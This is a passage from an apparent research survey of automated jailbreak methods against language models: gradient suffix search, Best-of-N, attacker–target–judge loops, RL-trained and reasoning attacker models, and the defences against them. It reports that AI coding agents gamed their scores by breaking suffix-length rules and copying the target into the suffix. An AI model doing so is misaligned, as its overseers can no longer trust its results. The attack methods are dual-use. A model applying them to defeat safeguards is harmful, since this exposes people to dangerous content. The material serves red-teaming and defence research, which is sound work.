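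TASO alternates between optimising a suffix and revising the prompt template. It first optimises the suffix to make agreement more likely, using GCG or a similar method. If the answers still fail, an attacker model summarises what went wrong and adds an instruction to the template to prevent each kind of failure. The suffix search then starts again with the new template. On Llama 2 7B, the share of agreeing answers that were harmful rose from 70% with the initial template to 88% with the improved one.

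Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 88% for TASO on that model, compared with 44% for GCG. However, the GCG figure comes from an earlier paper, and TASO had a stronger starting template and several more chances to succeed. When they kept the starting template fixed and optimised only the suffix, with a similar query limit, the ASR was 70%. This suggests that improving the template during the attack accounts for about 18 points of the 44-point gap between TASO and GCG.

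The benefit also varied between models. On Llama 3 8B, the full method succeeded on 88% of requests, suffix optimisation alone on 10% and template optimisation alone on none. On Llama 3.1 70B, suffix optimisation alone succeeded on 100% and the full method on 88%. These tests used only 50 requests, so one request changes the result by two points. TASO also used far fewer queries than GCG's standard 256,000, averaging about 2,400 on Llama 2 7B and 21,600 on Llama 3 70B, partly because it stopped as soon as a judge recorded a success.

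Geisler and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed opening phrase with an objective that scores whole answers. Their attack uses REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to maximise a reward. Here the aim is to find a prompt *x* with the highest expected reward,

E[*r*(*y*)], where *y* is an answer drawn from P(*y* | *x*).

As *Claudini* describes it, the attack collects several answers to the current prompt, and an automated judge scores each one for harmfulness. The search then favours prompt changes that make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. An answer that agrees and then refuses gets a low score. The attacker also doesn't have to guess how a successful answer will begin.

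This objective is closer to what the attacker wants, but it takes more computation. In the implementation that *Claudini* describes, choosing between candidates took about four times as many runs of the model per step as it does with the usual method. The search may also find prompts that the judge wrongly scores as successful, as Nasr and colleagues warned.

Other successors to GCG change different parts of the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* lists several, including AmpleGCG, which trains a model on successful suffixes to generate new ones; DSN, which also lowers the probability of a refusal; and SlotGCG, which looks for the best places to insert the tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) uses the model's internal signals of refusal to guide the search.

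It is hard to tell how much these changes help, because each paper tends to use its own models and settings. *Claudini* gave 33 methods the same amount of computation and tested how well each could make models output random sequences of tokens. At their published settings, most did worse than plain GCG, including several presented as improvements on it. The direction-first ranking from *TAO-Attack* was among the few that did better. These results suggest that many of the proposed changes are not better search methods in general. A method that did poorly could still be good at jailbreaking, because the test left out features designed specifically for that purpose, such as REINFORCE's harmfulness judge.

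### Coding agents that design attacks

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged gradient-based attacks on text to be "still unreliable" and recommended methods that work directly with wording. They argued that a small change in a prompt can have a large and unpredictable effect on the answer, and that the attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning. Expert humans routinely outperform these attacks. Against images, however, simple gradient methods had broken most defences more reliably than any human could.

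Their own experiments provide little direct evidence for this verdict. They used GCG against only one of the twelve defences they broke, an optimised system prompt called RPO. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as their reinforcement learning attack (98%). The verdict rests mainly on earlier studies, in which researchers often ran GCG with standard settings and limited computing power.

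*Claudini* tests whether better algorithms can improve that record. It gave AI coding agents the code and results of the 33 existing methods and asked them to write a better one. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next version, usually without human help. Like GCG, the agents' programs search for a suffix using the target model's gradients, and the agents didn't write any jailbreak prompts themselves.

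In the first experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 developed algorithms to get harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The agent worked with a single request, and the researchers then tested its algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 48% of these past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% through. Success meant only that the classifier labelled a request as safe, so a real attacker would still have to jailbreak the model behind it.

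A second experiment tested whether the algorithms would generalise. The agents developed them on small models from three families, again using random sequences of tokens as targets so that the algorithms could not exploit the meaning of a phrase. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, trying to make it output the word "Hacked" instead of carrying out the user's instruction. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automated tuning. The algorithms still needed the new model's weights to find a suffix, whereas Zou and colleagues reported that finished suffixes worked on models whose weights they did not have.

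The agents' algorithms beat older methods on average, but not on every model. Across five small models, the two best agent-written algorithms had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned existing method and 4.43 for plain GCG. On Llama 2 7B, they had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than plain GCG's 4.15 and clearly worse than a tuned version's 3.05.

Most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck, such as changing some tokens at random and continuing from there. The library of earlier attacks was also important. The Claude agent's best loss was 0.12 with the full library, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access.

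The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. In one run, after about 95 versions, the Claude agent began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and reusing the best suffix from previous runs. This lowered the loss on the development request but did not help on new ones. An agent based on GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target text, so it could put the target into the suffix. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison. Attacks designed by agents therefore need testing on requests that the agents could not use during development.

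These results weaken the case that gradient attacks on text are inherently unreliable. Some earlier failures came from poor algorithms and insufficient tuning, and *Claudini* argues that nobody should trust a new defence until it has survived attacks developed by agents. But a fifth of the requests in the first experiment still failed, and the study did not compare its algorithms with expert humans or with the other attacks that Nasr and colleagues preferred. The researchers say that their results are not a step change in jailbreak strength and that the algorithms work only with white-box access to the target.

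Coding agents can also improve attacks that do not use gradients. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent repeatedly edits a program that generates jailbreak prompts. A fixed test runs the program against several target models, and three judges score the answers. The agent keeps an edit if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. It also receives the judges' reasons and separate results for each technique and target, which can show why a version failed. The agent can rewrite any part of the program, including its strategy, while GCG can only change the tokens in a suffix.

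## How far does search get without access to the model's internals?

An attacker without access to a closed model's gradients can transfer a suffix from an open model, or search on the closed model directly using the probabilities or text that its interface returns.

### Random search guided by output probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, replaced GCG's gradient with trial and error. Their program adds a suffix to the request, then changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at random and queries the model, repeating this step up to 10,000 times. It keeps a change only if the model becomes more likely to open its answer with a word of agreement.

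A gradient estimates the effect of every possible swap at once, whereas random search learns about one change per query. Even so, random search needs far fewer queries when the attacker can see the model's output probabilities than when only the text is visible. Suppose a change doubles the chance that the model starts its answer by agreeing, from 0.01% to 0.02%. An attacker who can see probabilities can detect this with one query per version. An attacker who sees only text would have to count how many answers agree, and would need around 100,000 answers per version to tell the two apart reliably.

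Andriushchenko and colleagues reported an ASR of 100% on 50 harmful requests for each of 12 models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 2. They counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4, as judge, gave it the highest score. Random search explains only part of this result, because every attack started from a hand-written template, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the template alone reached 100%. On the Llama models, it was important to start each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

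Providers can make this search much harder by not reporting probabilities. Anthropic's interface did not report them, so the researchers could not use random search on Claude. They instead jailbroke the Claude models by transferring a prompt from GPT-4 Turbo or by writing the opening of Claude's answer themselves, which the interface allowed at the time. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Those attacks stopped working after OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported probabilities.

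### Evolutionary search guided by the answer

Without probabilities, a program can still get graded feedback by measuring how close each answer comes to the one it wants. *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023) does this with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. Create a population of candidate prompts.
2. Send them to the model and score its answers.
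3. Select candidates as parents, usually favouring high scorers, and combine parts of them to make new ones.
4. Change some of the new candidates at random, then return to step 2.

According to the survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024), the score is the cosine similarity between the model's answer and a target answer. The program computes a single embedding for each whole text. If these embeddings are *u* and *v*, then

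similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|).

The value is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. A partial answer usually scores higher than a flat refusal, so the search can improve before any attack succeeds. However, a refusal that discusses the subject at length may also score well. Other evolutionary attacks start from paraphrases of the request and also reward candidates for keeping its meaning, or use a language model to propose changes.

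A provider can't hide its model's answers, but it can make failures uninformative. If a safety classifier replaces every blocked answer with the same stock message, all the blocked prompts get the same score, and the search algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

### Best-of-N: random variations of one request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made many random variations of a request and sent them to the model until one produced a harmful answer. No attempt used the results of an earlier one, so the method needs no score to guide it.

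For text, their program shuffled letters within words, capitalised letters at random and replaced a few characters. For images, it drew the request in random fonts, colours, sizes and positions on a background of coloured blocks. For audio, it changed the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and mixed in noise, music or other speech.

Hughes and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench requests, trying up to 10,000 variations of each in text and 7,200 as images or audio. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per request.

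| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 67% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When the researchers sent each text request once, unchanged, the attack success rate was 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They checked all flagged answers by hand, an important step because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found many false alarms with this attack. However, they counted any answer with relevant information as a success, even if it was incomplete, and they switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

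Varying the prompt worked much better than repeating it unchanged. With 500 attempts per request on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Best-of-N had an ASR of 24% on text, compared with about 7% for repetition. The attack still worked with random sampling of the model's answers turned off, though its ASR on text fell by 1 to 28 percentage points. The researchers found no clear link between particular variations and the requests they worked on, and concluded that the variations help mainly by adding randomness to the input.

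The first few hundred attempts were cheap and produced most of the successes, while further attempts added less and less. On GPT-4o, 100 variations per request cost about $9 and gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% after 100 attempts for $14, 63% after 1,000 for $135 and 78% after 10,000 for $1,352. These costs include the automated judge, which accounted for 95% of the total on the cheapest models.

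### Why success follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with a power law. For *N* attempts per request,

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*).

A large *a* means few requests succeed early on, and a large *b* means extra attempts help more. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives *a* = 3.44 and *b* = 0.312 for text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With this *b*, ten times as many attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). The formula gives an ASR of 44% at 100 attempts, 67% at 1,000 and 82% at 10,000, a few percentage points above the measured values.

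If each independent attempt at a single request has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts, 95% after 3,000 and almost 100% after 10,000. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential pattern for individual requests in the Best-of-N data, although the average across requests followed a power law, which is much slower.

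The difference arises because some requests are much harder than others. The table compares two invented sets of requests with the same average chance of success per attempt, 2.8%. Every request in the uniform set has that chance, while the mixed set is split equally among requests with chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Attempts per request | ASR, mixed set | ASR, uniform set |
|---|---|---|
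| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% | Almost 100% |

In the mixed set, the easy requests succeed early, so the attacker spends most attempts on the hard ones. Each tenfold increase in attempts mainly adds successes on the next hardest group, so the average success rate rises slowly.

An exact power law needs a continuous spread of difficulty. Let *f*(*p*) describe how common it is for a request to have a chance *p* per attempt. If *f*(*p*) is close to *C* × *p*^(*b*−1) when *p* is near zero, then for large *N*

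share of requests still unbroken = ∫ (1 − *p*)^*N* *f*(*p*) d*p* ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × *N*^(−*b*),

where *C* and Γ(*b*) are constants. When this share is small, it is approximately −log(ASR), which gives the power law. If *b* is below 1, as it was for all the models that followed the law, *f*(*p*) increases towards zero, so very hard requests are common. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this pattern near zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

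A developer can use the curve to estimate the risk from larger attacks than it has the resources to run. Hughes and colleagues predicted the final ASR from the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were usually too low for models that ended with a high ASR. The researchers suggest that the attack may eventually work on any request, but their data cover only the first 10,000 attempts. If some requests have no chance of success, the ASR will level off below 100%.

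In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the curve is not a true power law because *b* increases as the attacker makes more attempts. In his model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so forecasts with a fixed *b* will underestimate the success of large attacks. This could explain why some of Hughes and colleagues' predictions were too low. Biroli fitted his model to 100 variations per request and used it to predict the results for 10,000. But he tested only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added noise to the model's embeddings, which requires white-box access.

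### When repeated attempts are not independent

The calculation for a single request assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Biroli separates two sources of randomness that this assumption combines: the choice of variation and the model's random choice of words. Suppose one variation in 30 works 30% of the time and the others never work. The average chance of success is then 1% per attempt. Trying 100 different variations once each succeeds at least once about 63% of the time, but trying one variation 100 times succeeds only about 3% of the time, because the attacker will usually have picked one that never works.

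When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the model gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The attack therefore relied partly on finding a good variation and partly on randomness in the model's answers.

Attempts can also be copies of each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, where they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with random sampling switched off. The attempts were almost identical, so they amounted to only one. The researchers reran the experiments with random sampling on, and they recommend checking how many of the answers to each request are different.

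Schaeffer and colleagues note that the original Best-of-N researchers sampled in batches of 60 and stopped once a request succeeded, so the attempts were not fully independent. They expect this to have only a minor effect on their account of the power law.

### Best-of-N against newer models and defences

Later studies use Best-of-N as a baseline for new attacks. ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that Best-of-N succeeded on 13% of harmful goals with GPT-5, compared with 53% for a newer attack. The 13% rate is far below the 89% on GPT-4o, but the newsletter does not give the number of attempts Best-of-N had, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

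"Best-of-N" can also refer to a different attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports "Best-of-N" ASRs of 27% to 59% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 120 attempts per request, but an attacker model wrote each prompt, so the result does not show that random spelling changes still work on a 2026 model.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the original text attack on three small open models. With 100 attempts per request, the attack's ASR was 62% to 92% without a defence and at most 3% with SAGE, a defence that tells the target model to assess each request before answering. When the researchers instead presented each request as a code-completion task and sent that same prompt 100 times, the ASR against SAGE was 67% on Llama 3.1 8B, 22% on Qwen2.5 7B and 15% on Gemma 2 9B. When they counted only answers with useful practical detail, it fell to 24%, 8% and 1%.

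SAGE was vulnerable to repetition because the target model assessed safety and wrote its answer in a single output, so each new attempt gave it another chance to make the wrong assessment. A separate classifier with no randomness gives the same verdict every time it checks the same prompt, but varying the prompt can change that verdict. With a classifier screening requests to Llama 3.1 8B, variation raised the number of requests broken from 13 to 57 out of 100.

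A high rate of blocked attempts can hide these losses. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of 10,000 attempts, but the 20 or so that got through succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests.

### What limits on attempts can achieve

If an attacker needs many attempts, a provider can defend its model by limiting the number allowed. If each attempt at a request has a 0.001 chance of success, a limit of 50 attempts reduces the overall chance to about 5%. Limits do much less for easy requests. Best-of-N succeeded on 34% of the test requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 50 attempts. A rate limit that only slows attempts doesn't change the final chance of success for an attacker who is willing to wait.

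Account bans can be more effective, even if the provider misses most attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance *q* of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*].

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the account is banned. Without bans, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed. With them, the attacker would need about 11 accounts on average, so the protection depends on how hard new accounts are to get and whether the provider can link them.

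The provider also has to recognise repeated attempts. *LIAR* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, says that people and perplexity filters can easily spot the garbled text that Best-of-N produces. Matching one attempt with another is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that standardising capital letters, spacing and character forms did not make any of the Best-of-N variations identical. A provider that counts only identical prompts would miss the attack, so providers need to compare what the prompts ask for.

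An attacker can also make each attempt more likely to work. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a many-shot prompt that, used alone, had an ASR of only 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination reduced the number of attempts per request needed to reach an ASR of 74% from about 6,000 to 274.

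## What changes when language models write the attacks?

Best-of-N changes prompts at random and doesn't use refusals to choose what to try next. A person can often guess from a refusal which word or framing caused it, then write something different. Since 2023, researchers have used a second language model, called the attacker model, to do this.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, describe the loop that PAIR and its successors share:

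1. The attacker model reads its instructions and a harmful request, then writes a prompt meant to get the target model to comply.
2. The target model answers.
3. A judge model grades the answer and returns feedback.
4. The attacker model reads its earlier prompts, the answers and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.

PAIR repeatedly revises a single prompt. Tree of Attacks, which Anay Mehrotra and colleagues published later in 2023, generates several revisions at each step, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. Automated versions of Crescendo make their revisions over the course of a conversation instead.

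These attacks need only chat access to the target model, and their prompts read like ordinary English, so perplexity filters have difficulty detecting them. Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so early studies used attacker models with little safety training. Panfilov and colleagues trained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing.

Revising prompts using feedback can work less well than writing many separate prompts. In tests of their method Red-TTT, Hu and colleagues gave several attacks the same small attacker model, Qwen2.5 7B, and 120 prompts per request. Averaged over four target models, the ASR per request was 14% for PAIR and 15% for Tree of Attacks, compared with 56% when the attacker model wrote 120 separate prompts without seeing any results. A small model may learn little from a long record of failures, and repeated revision can get stuck on a poor first idea.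 A larger attacker model might make better use of the feedback.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also relied on quantity. Its attacker model writes 1,000 to 10,000 prompts from a simple instruction with no human-designed strategies. A small open model then stands in for the target, and only prompts that work on it every time count as finished attacks. On HarmBench requests, the method had an ASR of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5, compared with 39.0% and 3.0% for PAIR. The comparison is probably uneven, because the paper's Best-of-N figures match those of Hughes and colleagues, who used their own judge and up to 10,000 attempts.

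### Training a model to attack

Reinforcement learning can make the attacker model itself better at writing jailbreaks. The attacker's policy, π_θ(*a* | *x*), is the probability that a model with weights θ writes prompt *a* when given request *x*. A judge gives each resulting answer a reward *r*, and training tries to raise the average reward *J*. The policy gradient shows how to change the weights:

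∇*J*(θ) = E[*r* × ∇log π_θ(*a* | *x*)].

The term ∇log π_θ(*a* | *x*) is the change in weights that would make prompt *a* more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes successful prompts change the weights more. The formula uses only the attacker's gradients, so the target can be a closed model.

Many recent attacks use a variant called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The attacker model writes a group of prompts for the same request, and each prompt gets an "advantage",

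*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every prompt in the group gets the same reward, there is nothing to learn from.

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers in this way against GPT-4.1. Their judge marked each answer out of 10 for relevance to the request (*a*), harmfulness (*c*) and detail (*d*), which gave

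reward = *a* × (*c* + *d*) / 200.

An answer to a different question scores zero, however harmful it is. A relevant and harmful but vague answer, with marks of 9, 8 and 2, scores 0.45, so the attacker also learns from partial success. A second reward grades the prompt itself, because the attacker could otherwise shift to easier requests.

The table gives the ASR on HarmBench requests to GPT-4.1. A different judge from the one used in training scored these answers.

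| Attacker model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, one message | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, up to five messages | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, one message | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, up to five messages | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, a reasoning model, one message | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The reasoning model started near zero because it tended to recognise the task as harmful and hold back. But removing an attacker's refusals was not enough to make it good at attacking. A version of GPT-4o trained to be unsafe reached only 11.5% in conversations of up to five messages. A Qwen2.5 14B model without refusals reached 55%, slightly less than the unmodified model. Attackers evidently learn something from training against a target that they don't get from general ability or willingness to attack.

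Using several messages, the 14B attacker also had an ASR of 82% to 89% on three small models that it had never trained against. A survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), describes similar "investigator agents", some with only 1 billion parameters, that jailbroke much larger models.

### Collapse onto a few attacks

During training, Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker came to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. GRPO tends to cause this narrowing to a single framing. Suppose the attacker uses two framings equally, and one works 80% of the time and the other 60%. The average is 70%, so the second framing has a negative advantage on average, and each update makes it rarer even though it usually works.

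The researchers added a reward for less predictable wording. The attacker then used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but it still placed each request in a fictional or professional scenario. Its attack success rate also fell from 84% to 73%. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly, since wording can vary while the strategy stays the same.

*Jailbreak-Zero* treats this as a trade-off between success and variety. It removes near-duplicates from the attacker's training data and can instruct the attacker to avoid topics it has already covered. Variety matters to a developer who uses such a model for red-teaming, because an attacker with a 90% ASR may have found one weakness many times. Fixing that weakness could bring the ASR close to zero while other weaknesses remain.

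### Training the attacker and defender together

A developer can also use a trained attacker to improve the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the two models in turn, keeping one fixed while they trained the other for a few steps. On harmful requests, the target's reward was 1 minus the attacker's reward for the answer. On harmless requests, the target earned a reward for helpful answers, since otherwise it could earn a high reward by refusing everything.

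They compared the result with two earlier methods. In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame trains two separate models by comparing better and worse outputs. All three methods started from Qwen2.5 7B as the defender. The first three rows of the table give attack success rates, where lower is better, and the last row gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

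| Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 21.2% |
| DAN-style prompts | 39.3% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 93.6% |

AdvGame produced the most resistant model, but that model also refused many more harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their defender still failed on 24% of the DAN-style prompts, and they suspect the attacker's narrow range left it unprepared for other styles. All these tests use fixed sets of prompts, so they don't show how well the trained defenders would resist a new attacker trained against them.

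Training with a stronger attacker, a 14B model instead of a 7B one, produced a safer defender. When both models started without earlier adversarial training, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The researchers therefore trained the attacker alone first.

### An attacker that learns during the attack

A trained attacker model normally keeps the same weights throughout an attack. If it rarely writes the kind of prompt that would work on a particular request, sampling more prompts helps little. Red-TTT continues training the attacker during the attack. It divides its 120 prompts into rounds and updates a small set of added weights after each round. For the next request, it discards those weights and starts again from the original attacker.

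Hu and colleagues had to adapt the training in two ways. On hard requests, every early prompt may fail, so a plain success-or-failure score would give the attacker nothing to learn from. They used graded scores that also credit partial compliance. And because one working prompt is enough, the attacker should pursue the best result instead of a good average. For a group of *n* prompts, they replaced GRPO's advantage with

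*A_i* = exp(β*r_i*) / Σ exp(β*r_j*) − 1/*n*,

where a larger β favours the highest scores more strongly. Here are both versions for four invented scores, with β = 3:

| Score | GRPO advantage | Red-TTT advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −1.31 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| 0.7 | +0.53 | +0.01 |
| 1.0 | +1.31 | +0.38 |

GRPO makes both of the better prompts more likely, while the new rule puts nearly all the reinforcement on the best one. Red-TTT also keeps the best prompts from earlier rounds in its training data, so a good prompt found by chance isn't lost when the weights change.

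Across four targets and three kinds of attacker, the average ASR rose from 55.9% with fixed weights to 72.4% with Red-TTT, using 120 prompts per request in both cases. On Llama 3 8B, the simplest attacker would have needed about 17 times as many prompts to do as well without updating its weights. The gain depends on the method's design, since most changes to a single component brought the ASR back to roughly the level of the fixed attacker.

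The same HarmBench classifier helped guide the attack and judge the results, which could inflate the attack success rate. Hu and colleagues therefore had a Gemini model rescore the simplest attacker's final answers under stricter rules, which required an answer to be unsafe, relevant and useful.

| Target | Fixed attacker, original judge | Red-TTT, original judge | Fixed attacker, strict judge | Red-TTT, strict judge |
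|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% | 66.0% | 25.5% | 31.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.0% | 71.5% | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 44.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% |

Red-TTT stayed ahead on every target, but its average lead shrank from 19 points to 7.5. The stricter rules explain only part of the drop. On gpt-oss-20b, Gemini counted 7.5% as successes even when it used the original judge's instructions. The fixed attacker's ASR fell about as sharply, although it never trained on the judge's scores. This is probably because choosing the best of 120 answers also selects for the judge's mistakes. The evidence that learning during an attack helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for an ASR of 72%.

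Screening prompts with each of three safety classifiers reduced the fixed attacker's ASR on Llama 3 8B by 14 to 19 points, and Red-TTT's ASR remained about 13 points higher than the fixed attacker's in each case. The training happens on the attacker's own computer, where the provider can't observe it. But the 120 prompts still have to reach the target, so account monitoring remains a possible defence.

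### Writing the prompt to fit the answer

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so an attacker model has to guess which prompt will lead to a harmful answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich gave such a model a conversation in which the user's message was blank and the assistant's harmful answer had already begun. The model filled in a message that could plausibly have come before that answer.

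Bayes' rule gives a way to understand this:

P(prompt | answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt).

The attack tends to produce prompts that make the target answer likely and also read naturally, whereas GCG optimises only for the first property. Both probabilities come from the diffusion model's learned distribution of conversations, so the prompts may not transfer to other models.

This attack had an attack success rate of 53% on GPT-5, compared with 13% for Best-of-N. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that Best-of-N was the next best automated method, and that the attack's prompts came from LLaDA 8B, a small open-weight diffusion model. In tests on small models, the attack was competitive with leading methods and often needed less computation. If the result holds up, a small model can produce attacks that work on GPT-5 without using GPT-5's answers. The newsletter suggests that developers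 could use the same prompts to train classifiers.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models write out a plan before they answer. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether such models could run a whole attack without human help. They used four attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) against nine targets. For each conversation, the attacker received general instructions about jailbreaking and one of 70 harmful requests. The conversation began with "Hi!" and lasted ten turns. The targets saw the full conversation, unlike those in PAIR.

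In the study, three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed help that a layperson could follow. The best-known result, a success rate of 97.14%, means that 68 of the 70 requests drew an answer scored 5 at least once. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each request had 360 chances. The survey mentioned above repeats the number as an "overall success rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that 97% of attacks worked.

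The results for individual targets are more informative. This table shows them for seven of the nine targets. A request counts as a success if any of the four attackers succeeded with it.

| Target | Requests with a top-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 (34%) |
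| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 (33%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 (3%) |

The attackers differed almost as much. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they succeeded, but Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

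The conversations clearly made a difference. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant target on this measure, gave top-scoring answers to only about 4%. The evidence that the attacker had to be a reasoning model is weaker. It comes from a test in which one non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, was the attacker for a small subset of the requests and got four top scores in 900 answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Qwen2.5 attackers, also non-reasoning models, did very well after training.

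A simple defence also worked in a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had requested or escalated towards harmful content. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer. The researchers did not measure how many harmless conversations it would disrupt.

### The capability gap

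Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking the safeguards of older ones, but their four attackers are too few to establish a trend. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using PAIR, Tree of Attacks, Crescendo and a persuasion-based attack called PAP. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and gave each attack up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

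An attacker's average ASR rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Scores on social-science subjects, including psychology, predicted success better than scores on science and mathematics, perhaps because these attacks work largely by persuasion. More capable targets were harder to break, and the ASR fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

For each target, they fitted a curve of the form

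logit(ASR) = *c* + *k* × [logit(*s*_attacker) − logit(*s*_target)],

where *s* is an MMLU-Pro score between 0 and 1, and logit(*p*) = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. The bracket is the capability gap, *k* is how strongly it matters, and *c* sets the ASR when the two models are equally capable. Take an attacker that scores 60%, with invented values of *c* = 0 and *k* = 2. The predicted ASR is 84% if the target scores 40%, 50% if it scores 60%, and 12% if it scores 80%.

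If this account is right, new open-weight models put older systems at greater risk, and any attacker of fixed ability, including a human, becomes less effective as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues forecast how human red-teamers would fare by treating a person as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%.

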